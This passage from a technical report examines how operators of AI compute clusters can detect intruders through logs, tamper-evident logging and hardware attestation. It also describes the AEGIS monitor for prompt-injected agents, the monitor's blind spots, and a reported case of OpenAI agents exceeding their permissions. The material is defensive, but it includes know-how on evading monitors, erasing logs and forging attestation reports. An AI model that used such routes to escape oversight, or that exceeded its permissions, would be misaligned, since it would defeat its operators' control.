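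Secure Boot avoids part of this problem because its check starts before the software that an intruder would normally change. Secure Boot on Firepower devices would detect the ROM change found on the older firewalls, according to the 2025 order as reported in HSToday's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco*. But FIRESTARTER later persisted on Firepower devices in another way, so an operator needs to know which parts of a device's software the check covers.

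### Watching the device from outside

A firewall forwards other devices' traffic but rarely needs to open connections of its own. Yoder and colleagues advise operators to list the management address of every appliance and search network records for connections that start from those addresses. Normally an appliance uses its management address to contact the internet only to download updates or send crash reports to its maker. A connection to any other destination is a strong reason to examine the device. Operators can also block all outbound connections from management addresses except those to the maker, which would stop much malware from reaching its controllers.

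As in the test of a GPU server, the records must come from separate equipment, such as another firewall or a sensor on the cable. CISA's discovery of FIRESTARTER shows that this kind of monitoring can work when patching has failed.

Monitoring network traffic can still miss a careful intruder. Some BRICKSTORM samples contacted their controllers through Cloudflare and Heroku, cloud services that many companies use. One BRICKSTORM sample had a built-in delay and would have produced no suspicious traffic for months. Salt Typhoon hid stolen data among the traffic of busy network equipment.

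LINE VIPER is even harder to catch this way because the intruders contact the firewall first, so a search for connections that the firewall starts would find nothing. The intruders can send commands to LINE VIPER inside what looks like a VPN login attempt, and the answers return over the same encrypted connection.

### Reviewing settings, accounts and logins

Routers and firewalls keep their rules in configuration files. The NSA advises operators to collect the current configuration of every network device and compare it with the last approved version. The reviewer looks for new accounts, unexplained routes, tunnels to unfamiliar networks and rules that allow traffic from unknown addresses. This review suits campaigns like Salt Typhoon, whose intruders relied heavily on the routers' own functions.

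Comparing two snapshots can miss anything that happened between them. In one BRICKSTORM case, an intruder created a vCenter account, gave it administrator rights, installed the backdoor and deleted the account, all in under 13 minutes. A weekly comparison of account lists would have found no change, although vCenter's audit log recorded each step. Another intruder gave an account a name similar to that of a real backup account, so a hurried reviewer might have approved it. The approved version can also include the intruder's changes if somebody saved it after the break-in.

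Intruders are often easier to spot from logins than from settings. Administrators normally connect from their own computers or a management server, and NSA points out that one router should not usually log in to another. Yoder and colleagues similarly treat a login from an appliance to a Windows machine as suspicious. Some of these logins are legitimate, such as when a VPN gateway looks up a user or an approved scanner tests for flaws, so the operator needs a list of the accounts used for them. In a GPU cluster, an operator could raise an alarm whenever a firewall or switch tries to log in to a BMC.

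The time of day can also help defenders spot intruders. The intruders who copied virtual machines worked mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Activity at those hours would stand out at an American law firm but not at a cloud company with engineers on several continents.

The main weakness of login reviews is that a login with a stolen password looks normal. If the intruder also connects through a tunnel, the log may show a familiar internal address. LINE VIPER can bypass the VPN's login checks, which could leave no ordinary login for the reviewer to find.

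### Removing an intruder without warning them

When an operator finds one infected device, NSA recommends working out the full extent of the break-in before cleaning it, then closing every route in at the same time where possible. The Salt Typhoon intruders kept several ways in and sometimes broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anybody had noticed them. In BRICKSTORM intrusions, one compromised appliance typically served as the main base and two or more others as backups.

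Waiting is risky because the intruder keeps access in the meantime. In a cluster, the intruder might be able to erase servers during a training run. An operator might therefore reasonably cut off the BMCs first, even if this alerts the intruder and makes the investigation less complete.

### The US directive on unsupported edge devices

In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US federal civilian agencies to remove edge devices that their makers no longer support. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines these as devices that the manufacturer no longer updates or monitors for defects. The directive does not directly bind private companies, but CISA, the FBI and the NCSC urge everyone to follow it.

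CISA has ordered US federal agencies to immediately update the edge devices that they can safely update. Within three months they must list the unsupported ones, and within a year they must replace those that were already past their support dates, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Further deadlines follow at 18 months and two years. Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation* reported that CISA compiled a preliminary list of devices that have lost support or soon will, to help agencies with the first stage.

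The directive also covers agencies' contracts for managed network hardware and for services that others host for them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*. A company that hosts AI services for a federal agency might therefore have to replace equipment to keep the contract. The directive would not affect a cluster with no federal customers.

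Replacing old equipment would have helped against RayInitiator, which infected ageing models without Secure Boot, but would not have stopped FIRESTARTER, because Cisco was still issuing updates for the firewalls it infected. An agency that fully complies with the directive removes the easiest targets but still has to look for intruders in its newer devices.

### Has any of this reached an AI cluster?

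The investigators mostly describe victims by sector. Yoder and colleagues mention technology companies and providers of online software, and the governments mention telecoms, information technology and public bodies. None of these descriptions identifies an AI developer's training or serving cluster. Some of the unnamed technology companies may run AI systems, but that would not show that the intruders reached those systems.

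This silence is weak evidence that AI clusters have been safe, because victims seldom want publicity and a company can report only what it has found. The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM* reported that Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, expected many organisations that searched for the BRICKSTORM group to discover that it had been in their networks for some time. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported that Google also expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two years. That period runs until at least September 2027.

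A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. If break-ins happen at a steady rate, the number still undiscovered at any moment is the rate multiplied by the average dwell time. Suppose intruders entered ten AI companies a year. With a dwell time of 393 days, the number of hidden intrusions would be

*10 per year × 393 ÷ 365 ≈ 11*

If there were ten intrusions a year, each with a dwell time of 11 days, an average of about 0.3 undetected intrusions would be under way at any moment, so most of the time there would be none. The rate of ten a year is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

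The lack of public reports is some evidence that the most disruptive kinds of attack have not happened. If an intruder had shut down a large training run or wiped a thousand servers, the operator would have noticed at once, and many employees and customers would probably have heard about it. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against an intruder who reads files or keeps a working password for later. Yoder and colleagues believe the BRICKSTORM group entered technology companies partly to steal valuable intellectual property and software providers to reach their customers, and such access would serve both aims.

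## Which logs would show unauthorised control, and can they be trusted?

An operator looking for a hidden intruder works mostly from logs, which record logins, restarts, changed settings and connections. NVIDIA (2026) requires the cloud companies that supply it with GPUs to deliver ten kinds of log, including those from BMCs and network switches. It also publishes these requirements as a reference for the rest of the industry. Where NVIDIA has no clear way to test a requirement, providers grade themselves and NVIDIA reviews the result. The document is therefore better evidence of what a large customer wants than of what providers do.

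### What each layer records

Each log covers only some of the things an intruder might do, and somebody's administrator rights usually include the power to erase it.

| Record | Acts of control it can show | Who could erase or falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC and Redfish logs | Restarts, changed settings | An administrator of the BMC, or malware in its firmware |
| VPN and privileged sessions | Who connected, from where and for how long | An administrator of the gateway or management server |
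| Cluster orchestration (such as Kubernetes) | Servers joining, new permissions, workloads started or deleted | An administrator of the orchestration software |
| Job scheduler (such as Slurm) | Which account ran which job on which servers | An administrator of the scheduler |
| Network fabric | Connections dropping and returning, changes to the separation between customers | An administrator of the switches or the software that manages them |
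| Firmware updates | When a component's software changed | An administrator of the BMC, or a compromised component that reports a false version |
| Outbound traffic | Which addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much it sent | An administrator of the network equipment that keeps the record |

The BMC's logs are closest to the hardware. NVIDIA's *System Logs*, part of the manual for the BMC on BlueField cards, describes two. The system event log records hardware and firmware events such as restarts, power faults and high temperatures. A second log, called the event log, adds configuration changes and security alerts. When somebody restarts the card, the system event log records the time and type of restart, but NVIDIA's sample entries have no field for the account that ordered it, and some give a time of day without a date.

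An administrator can clear either log with one command, and new entries overwrite the oldest once a log is full. The manual's example sets a capacity of 300 lines. At that size, a faulty cable that disconnects and reconnects hourly, adding two entries each time, would overwrite the record of a restart in about six days. According to the manual, no critical information is lost, but that can be true only if another machine copies the entries before they are erased.

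Session logs are better at identifying an account. A VPN gateway can record the username, the outside address and the length of the connection, and the management server behind it can record what the person did next. NVIDIA requires providers to route all BMC access through a specially secured management server. If a provider follows that rule, a BMC login from any other address is suspicious in itself. Providers must also log every manual action by staff under the name of the person who took it. High-risk actions need two authorised people, and the log must identify both.

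Kubernetes receives its commands through a central program, the API server, whose log can show an account gaining new rights or a server joining the cluster. NVIDIA requires providers to let customers view or export this log. The log records little about actions taken below Kubernetes. If somebody restarts a server through its BMC, for example, Kubernetes records only that the server went offline and came back.

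The scheduler's records are most useful when compared with other measurements. If a server's GPUs are busy but the scheduler shows no job there, somebody may be running work outside the scheduler. NVIDIA also asks for storage measurements broken down by Slurm job where possible, so an auditor could look for large model-file reads that don't belong to any job.

Network switches log when a server's connection drops and returns, and an intruder on the server cannot change those logs without also getting into the switches. NVIDIA recommends its UFM software for InfiniBand and its NetQ software for Ethernet, so operators of a cluster with both kinds of network may have two sets of records to search.

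Log entries for firmware updates are often uninformative. NVIDIA's sample entry for a successful update of the BlueField's BMC shows that the management software changed, but not the new version, the file's hash or the person responsible. An auditor has to find those details elsewhere, for example in the provider's record of approved changes.

A traffic log of the customer's network would miss a BMC that contacts external systems through the management network. NVIDIA's requirements include logs of all traffic entering and leaving the customer's virtual network, and separate measurements for the management network.

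### A server reinstalled at night

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen maintenance password on server 217, one of a thousand in a cluster. Four separate systems each record part of what happens.

| Time | Where the record is | What it shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:07 | Session log on the management server | The account "maint-04" logs in to the BMC of server 217 | An engineer on call is answering an alarm |
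| 02:12 | BMC event log | The server restarts | It had frozen |
| 02:16 | Log of the boot server, which supplies operating systems over the network | Server 217 receives an image with a different hash from last time | The operator is rolling out an update |
| 02:24 | Kubernetes audit log | Server 217 rejoins the cluster and can accept work | This follows any successful restart |

None of these entries would justify waking anyone on its own. Guo and Tomlinson point out that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so restarts at night are normal. Together, however, the entries show that somebody used the BMC to restart the server with different software, and that the cluster is now assigning work to that server.

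A rough calculation shows how unlikely a coincidence is. Suppose that on an ordinary night 2% of servers have a BMC login, 1% restart and 3% receive a new image. If these events were independent, the expected number of servers with all three would be

*1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.006*

or about one every 167 nights. The percentages are invented, and in practice the events are not independent, because a genuine repair produces the same sequence. The four records therefore establish what somebody did to the server but can't establish whether that person had permission.

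For that, the operator needs the maintenance records. NVIDIA requires providers to approve and document every change to production equipment before making it, and to give customers the dates and a description of each repair. If nobody approved work on server 217 that night, and the engineer responsible for "maint-04" was asleep, the operator has good evidence of unauthorised control. A careful intruder might choose a server with an open repair ticket, and the reviewer would then have to check whether the ticket called for a new operating system.

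The intruder could clear the BMC's log afterwards. The network switch would still show that the server's connection dropped at 02:12, and a BMC log with no restart at that time would not match that record. To remove every trace, the intruder would have to alter the logs of the management server, the BMC, the boot server, Kubernetes and the switch. That is hard if different people administer them, but if a single account controls them all, the intruder only needs to steal its password.

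The intruder could also avoid the boot server by mounting a disk image through the BMC. The boot server's log would then have no entry for that start, which is a clue if server 217 normally requests its image there every time it starts.

All of this depends on accurate clocks. If the BMC's clock is ten minutes slow, the restart will appear in its log at 02:02, before the login that caused it. An investigator can correct the error by comparing the times two machines recorded for the same event, such as the network connection dropping.

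### Whose account, and whose hands?

The account name in this example's log, "maint-04", may not identify a person. Several engineers might share the account, or an AI agent might use it to restart failed servers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures suggesting that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. In 45.6%, agents run on shared keys, and other organisations give them credentials that belong to people.

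The operator can make its logs clearer by giving every agent its own account with credentials that expire quickly. NVIDIA requires each automated account to have a known owner. An investigator then knows whom to ask, although the owner may not know why the agent acted.

### Thirty days of logs

NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to keep audit logs for at least 30 days. That is long enough to investigate a restart from the previous week, but far too short for intrusions like those in the BRICKSTORM cases, which went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. A 30-day log would cover less than 8% of that time and would no longer include the initial break-in.

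A second rule requires providers to preserve logs and other evidence of security incidents for at least 12 months. This rule presumably takes effect once somebody suspects an incident, and the provider may already have deleted relevant entries by then. Even if a provider kept every log for a year, by the end of a 393-day intrusion it would no longer have those from the first four weeks.

Some records can disappear much sooner. A server's console output, the text it displays while starting up, might show which installer ran on server 217. NVIDIA requires providers to keep it for only one day, though it prefers 30. The requirements refer to the telemetry section for the retention period of the measurements that investigators need, but that section sets only a deadline for delivery.

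Customers can solve much of this themselves. The September 2026 edition of the requirements obliges providers to let customers export audit logs, for example to their own storage. An earlier edition, NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* (2026), had the same 30-day minimum but did not mention export. A customer that copies the logs every day can keep them for two years or longer. Storage need not be expensive, since a billion 500-byte entries take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Traffic logs can be much larger, so a customer might keep only daily summaries of them after the first few months.

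Exporting logs also helps when a provider discovers a break-in. NVIDIA gives providers up to 24 hours to report a confirmed or high-severity compromise and 72 hours to report other incidents. Unless the provider immediately suspends routine deletion, each day of delay erases the provider's oldest remaining day of logs, but a customer with its own copy keeps those records.

### Making changes to a log detectable

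Keeping logs longer does not help if an intruder can rewrite them. The simplest protection is remote collection, in which each machine sends its log entries to another soon after writing them. NVIDIA requires at least 99.95% of telemetry records, including logs, to be available to the customer within 120 seconds. An intruder who takes over a server then has about two minutes to erase an entry before a copy exists elsewhere. However, 500 in every million records could arrive later without breaking the rule.

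Remote log collection works best if the collecting machine has different administrators from the servers it monitors. In Guo and Tomlinson's scheme, the logging systems are in the same Management Zone as the software that configures the servers. An intruder with broad rights in that zone might be able to change a server and then delete the central copy of the logs. A second copy held by the customer or another department would survive.

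A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each new entry *eₖ*, the logging system computes

*hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)*

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function and *hₖ₋₁* is the result for the entry before. Every hash therefore depends on all the earlier entries. If somebody changes entry 500, hash 500 no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from entry 500 onwards. To make this detectable, the operator regularly gives the latest hash to someone the intruder can't reach, often called a witness. The witness needs to keep only 32 bytes if the system uses SHA-256. Anyone can later recompute the chain and compare it with the witness's copy. Entries written since the last copy remain unprotected, so an operator that sends the hash once a day leaves up to a day's entries open to change.

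Checking a hash chain is slow when the log is long, because an auditor may have to recompute hundreds of millions of hashes to confirm that one old entry is unchanged. A Merkle tree gives the same protection with much shorter checks. The system hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The witness keeps this last hash, called the root.

Take a log with eight entries. To prove that entry 3 belongs to it, the operator supplies the entry and three other hashes: *h₄*, *h₁₂* (which covers entries 1 and 2) and *h₅₆₇₈* (which covers the last four). The auditor hashes entry 3 to get *h₃* and then computes

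*h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)*

*h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)*

*root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)*

If the result matches the witness's root, the entry is unchanged. The auditor does not need to see the other seven entries, which may belong to other customers.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with a billion entries needs

*log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9*

or 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's, so a witness can check that the operator has only added entries. Witnesses also have to compare roots with each other, because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different person.

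### Events that never reach the log

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect an entry from the moment it joins the log. They cannot detect an event that no machine recorded, or a false entry written by a compromised machine. The malware on Cisco firewalls described earlier removed chosen messages before the firewall sent them, so a Merkle tree built from the remaining messages would pass every check.

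If log entries are numbered, deleting any between the source and the collector leaves a gap in the numbers. Operators can also set an alarm for when a machine that normally sends a message every minute stops sending them. Neither method helps if malware suppresses one event before it is numbered and lets everything else through.

The better defence is to have several machines record the same event, as with server 217. This works only for acts that affect other machines. If an intruder reads a BMC's stored passwords and changes nothing, there may be no second record, and the operator might never find out.

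### Watching AI agents as they work

Logs often help only after the damage is done, because somebody has to read them and recognise the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI began investigating how its AI agents had exceeded their permissions inside its research infrastructure. The software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to 19 July. The company had seen warning signs weeks before a related breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

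*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a research system meant to shorten this delay on high-performance computing clusters, the shared machines that scientists use for large calculations. AEGIS looks for agents that have valid credentials but are following an attacker's instructions. An attacker can cause this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a file or message that the agent reads. Because the agent's login and permissions are genuine, login records would show nothing wrong.

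AEGIS starts with a profile of what each agent may do, including which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, which programs it may run and how much data it may send. It signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job so that an attacker can't swap in a more permissive one. A collector on each server records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to another machine, sends data or starts a program. The collector uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system.

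Every second, the collector signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the evidence with the profile. The verifier also compares agents with each other, so it can raise an alarm if one agent writes to a shared file and another reads it soon afterwards, even though each action looks harmless alone. AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its file access, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is. The verifier records its decisions in a hash chain.

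Li and colleagues tested the working AEGIS system on one server with 256 processor cores. They staged four kinds of attack, three times each: instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions left by another job on the same server, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to leak data. AEGIS detected all twelve attacks.

The median delay was about half a second, mostly because the researchers began each attack halfway through a one-second interval. An attack that starts just after a bundle leaves would go unnoticed for nearly a full second. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds.

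In these tests, the median leak before AEGIS caught the agents was at most 519 bytes, but the agents were sending very small amounts. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send about 625 megabytes in half a second, which is far less than a large model but more than enough for a file of passwords.

At the one-second setting, AEGIS's verifier used 0.039% of the processor's time. Its collector can add more overhead. A test program that only opened files took 24% longer, and one that only read files took 28% longer. These are worst cases, since real jobs spend most of their time on other work. In simulations of up to 500 agents, the overhead stayed below 5% in 14 of 16 configurations.

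The simulations also tested simpler defences. A filter for outgoing data, a log of file access and a strict sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) each caught two of the four attacks. A defence that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but only with an optional list of known attack patterns that is off by default. Without the list, it missed the compromised tool.

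Li and colleagues saw no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% at the 95% confidence level. A much lower rate could overwhelm an operator whose agents take thousands of actions a day.

The tests leave out the attackers who matter most for control of the hardware, because Li and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without full administrator rights and that the operating system's core, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy. They also chose the four attacks themselves, and they report no test against an attacker who knows the profile and stays within its limits, for instance by leaking data slowly to an approved address. They report no attempt to tamper with the hash chain either.

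AEGIS might therefore catch an agent that strays from its task on server 217 but miss the intruder who used the server's BMC to reinstall it with an operating system of their choice. The intruder could have altered that operating system so that the collector sends the verifier a normal report every second.

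## What does attestation prove about an AI server?

An intruder who replaces a server's operating system can make the new one send false reports about itself, so the operator needs evidence from a part of the server that the intruder does not control. In attestation, a chip in the server signs a record of the firmware and software that the server loaded, and another computer compares the record with the expected values. If the cluster had required this check before server 217 rejoined it, the intruder's operating system would probably have failed, because its hash differs from the approved one.

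An attestation report that passes verification is good evidence that genuine hardware loaded approved software, but much weaker evidence that only authorised people control the machine.

### A challenge and a signed answer

The computer that does the checking, the verifier, begins by sending the device a random number *n*. The device gathers its measurements *m*, which are hashes of its firmware, software and settings, and computes

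*s = Sign(private key, H(m ‖ n))*

The symbol ‖ means the device joins the two pieces of data end to end before hashing them. The private key belongs to that one device and should never leave its hardware. The device returns *m*, *s* and a chain of certificates that links its key to the maker's.

The verifier follows the chain up to a root certificate it already trusts, and checks whether the maker has revoked any certificate in the chain. It then checks the signature using the *n* it has just sent. An intruder can't reuse a good report recorded earlier, because that report contains a different number. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with their reference values, the hashes that approved firmware and software should produce.

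RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, names the parties in attestation. The device is the Attester, and its signed measurements are Evidence. The Verifier judges the Evidence and passes the result to a Relying Party, such as a scheduler deciding whether to admit a server. An Endorser vouches for the device's key, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the expected hashes. The Verifier Owner and the Relying Party Owner set the rules for what is acceptable. Different organisations can fill these roles, but with an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA makes the Attester, endorses its key, supplies the reference values and often runs the Verifier.

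Attestation protects something only if a failed check has consequences. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers (packaged programs that run in protected memory), a broker releases a secret, such as a decryption key, only after the verifier accepts the evidence. Under this rule, the intruder's version of server 217 could start but would not receive the model's decryption key.

### Measured boot

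A server starts in stages, and in measured boot each stage hashes the next one before running it. The server has to store these hashes where later software can't rewrite them. Many servers use a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with special registers, for this. Software cannot set such a register to a value of its choice. It can only add a measurement, and the chip then computes

*new = H(old ‖ measurement)*

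Suppose a server loads its firmware, then a boot loader, then an operating system. Real SHA-256 values are 64 characters long, so the example below replaces the hash with a toy function:

*new = (7 × old + measurement) mod 101*

Here "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The register starts at 0.

| Stage | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement with an altered boot loader | Register |
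|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 | 28 | 46 | 29 |
| Operating system | 30 | 24 | 30 | 31 |

The operating system is the same in both cases, but the final value is 31 instead of 24. The altered boot loader can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran.

The toy function is too weak for real use because the altered boot loader could report a false measurement of 23 for the operating system, which would bring the register back to 24. With SHA-256, finding such a value is not feasible.

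The final value shows only that something changed, so the server also keeps a list of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the list to confirm that the result matches the register, then checks the list to see which component is different.

Measured boot depends on trusting the first piece of code, because nothing measures that code before it runs. If someone alters it, the altered code can replace another component and still record the approved component's hash. Manufacturers therefore often put the first piece of code in read-only memory on the chip, where nobody can change it later, but this also means they cannot fix mistakes in it.

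### What confidential computing adds

A TPM reports on the host, but it doesn't stop the host's administrator from reading a tenant's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, as *C8s* (2026) explains. The processor also signs a report containing a measurement of the virtual machine at launch.

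Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the aim of secure enclaves as having different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. In a rented cluster, these would be the provider, the chip maker and the tenant. The tenant no longer has to trust the provider's administrators with its data, but it has to trust the chip maker more.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists three guarantees of confidential computing: outsiders can't read the protected memory, the hardware detects tampering with it, and the tenant can verify what software loaded. None of these prevents whoever controls the host from shutting the machine down, and NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model, the list of attacks that a design is supposed to withstand. Unauthorised control includes the power to stop a workload, so confidential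 computing can rule out only part of it.

### The GPU's own report

NVIDIA extended confidential computing to its GPUs with the H100 generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works, mostly by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The threat model assumes an attacker who may control the host, use the BMC and try to replace the GPU's firmware.

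During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports. Five certificates link that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware, and any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work.

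Gu and colleagues also tested how much the host can still read. Without confidential computing, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million positions they read in the GPU's control registers returned a non-zero value. With it switched on, 0.02% did, or 1,042 positions, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of these do. They also found that some messages between the processor and the GPU had encrypted contents but readable labels. An attacker on the host could follow which operations were under way and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

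The researchers ran their tests on a single H100, and much of the system is secret. They could not establish which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents name different ones.

Sources also disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. *C8s* describes it as encrypted, but Yin and Wang (2026) write in *The Serialized Bridge* that a firewall protects the memory and the chip does not encrypt it. Their speed measurements support this, since work inside the GPU ran almost as fast with protection as without. If they are right, an attacker who physically tapped the memory could read the data. Gu and colleagues consider tapping it difficult because the memory sits inside the chip's package, where probing could easily destroy the chip.

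Operators have a commercial reason to leave the protection off. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found that it reduced throughput when serving language models by 13–27%, because moving data between the processor and the GPU became much slower. A standard calculation still ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the throughput loss in one type of test. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, so the size of the loss is approximate.

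### Reports from the other components

A GPU server contains many other devices with their own firmware. SPDM, a protocol from the industry group DMTF, lets one component request certificates and measurements from another. The two components first negotiate a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. The queried device then sends its certificates, answers a challenge and returns signed measurements.

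A claim that a device "supports SPDM" can be misleading. Release notes for an early version of the firmware on NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card show that it could return the maker's certificates but not yet measurements, so a card with that firmware could not give any evidence of what it was running.

According to NVIDIA's documentation for an earlier release, the host's BMC usually sends the attestation challenges. An intruder who controls the BMC could therefore report that every component had passed. But the intruder can't forge the components' signatures, so an outside verifier should send its own challenge and check the signed evidence itself.

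The DPU needs two checks. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists one source of measurements for the BlueField card's processor and network parts and another for the card's own BMC. An auditor who reads only the first source would miss a change to the BMC's firmware.

Whether attestation covers the host's BMC depends on the server. Some servers have an external root of trust, a separate chip that checks the firmware of other chips. A DGX B300 has such chips for its BMC and BIOS, but a chip that blocks bad firmware is useful to a tenant only if the tenant can also get a signed report from it. Buyers should ask the server's maker whether tenants can get these reports before signing a contract.

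The table shows what an auditor can expect from current equipment. Most of the network entries come from the device list in NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

| Part | What a signed report can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and host | Boot firmware and operating system, through a TPM; a confidential virtual machine at launch, through TDX or SEV-SNP | What happens after the software loads |
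| GPU | Firmware, driver and configuration, on the H100 and later data centre models | Which virtual machine the GPU is working for |
| Host BMC | Firmware, if a separate chip measures it and makes the result available | Accounts and passwords; many servers may offer no report |
| DPU | BlueField-3's processor and network parts and, separately, its BMC | Who can log in to the card |
| Network card | Firmware of the ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 | Measurements on some early firmware |
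| Switch | NVLink switch chips, which connect the GPUs | The routing tables; NVIDIA's list names no InfiniBand or Ethernet switch |

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) calls the existing technologies a "patchwork" and argues for extending them to a whole data centre and combining them with verifiable physical security. He points out that many of the pieces exist but lack common standards, and that governments can't require them without such standards.

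Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began developing together as an attempt at a common design. Chip makers can build it into processors and other devices, where it measures the firmware and produces the device's attestation keys. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the design, which they can't do with most of NVIDIA's GPU security, but they still have to trust that a factory built a particular chip to that design.

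### Gaps between servers and tenants

The switch row doesn't show a problem for tenants who rent part of a server. On a B300 machine, eight GPUs share a set of NVLink switches, and host software called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs among tenants. Yin and Wang tested two tenants with two GPUs each. Each tenant could see only its own GPUs, so the separation evidently worked.

The tenants couldn't verify that it would keep working. Each tenant can check its own virtual machine, its GPUs and the apparent health of their connections, but not which version of Fabric Manager set up its share or the routing tables that determine where its data may go. The provider's administrators control both, so every GPU could still pass its check after they changed the connections between the GPUs. Yin and Wang work for Phala Network, which develops confidential computing software, so their openness about this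 gap makes their account easier to believe.

The launch measurement of a virtual machine can have gaps too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier research in which a malicious host used hardware description tables to run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. The measurement did not include those tables, so the attestation report was genuine and its hashes were correct despite the attack.

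### From a valid report to sole control

An attacker may still control a server even if every component has a complete and genuine report, because approved firmware can have serious flaws. For example, runZero found ways around the login in a version of OpenBMC, and a BMC running that version would still match its reference value. Operators can reduce this risk by refusing old versions, but they can't refuse a version for a flaw that nobody has reported.

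A machine can also change after the measurement. A server that started cleanly in January may have an intruder's code in its memory by March, like the vCenter server where intruders added a password-stealing program without changing the disk. Asking for a new report may not help, because the device would sign the January measurements again with a fresh random number. Some systems measure each program as it starts, which would catch a new file but not necessarily an attack on a program that is already running. Similarly, Otsuka and colleagues write that an AI agent's attestation-based credential authenticates "the container and not the content". An approved agent can still follow an attacker's instructions.

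The report doesn't list the administrators either. A forgotten support account on the BMC would not show up, because firmware hashes normally don't cover the account database, which changes whenever somebody adds a user or resets a password. Even if the report included the accounts, it could not show who knows the passwords or whether the tenant agreed to give those people access.

A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. An intruder's server can forward the verifier's challenge to an uncompromised server elsewhere and return that server's report as its own. The random number in the challenge does not prevent this, because the other server generates a fresh report using that number.

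The usual defence is to include the encrypted connection's public key in the signed report. The tenant encrypts its data with that key, so only the honest server can decrypt it. This works unless someone steals the signing key, because they can then sign a report containing their own connection key.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that stealing such keys is much cheaper than many people had assumed. The best-known attack is TEE.fail, named after the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that confidential computing creates. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the researchers observed the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. Their equipment, made with second-hand parts, cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They also needed physical access to the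 server and control of its operating system.

Researchers extracted Intel attestation keys from a machine that Intel's own system rated "UpToDate", meaning it had the required security updates. With such a key, they could sign attestation reports for unprotected workloads. They also extracted signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

The attack also undermined GPU attestation, although the researchers did not break into the GPU. A GPU's report is not tied to a particular virtual machine, according to the press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The tenant therefore relies on the protected virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to it. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications built with Phala's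 software then passed NVIDIA's check while running without protection.

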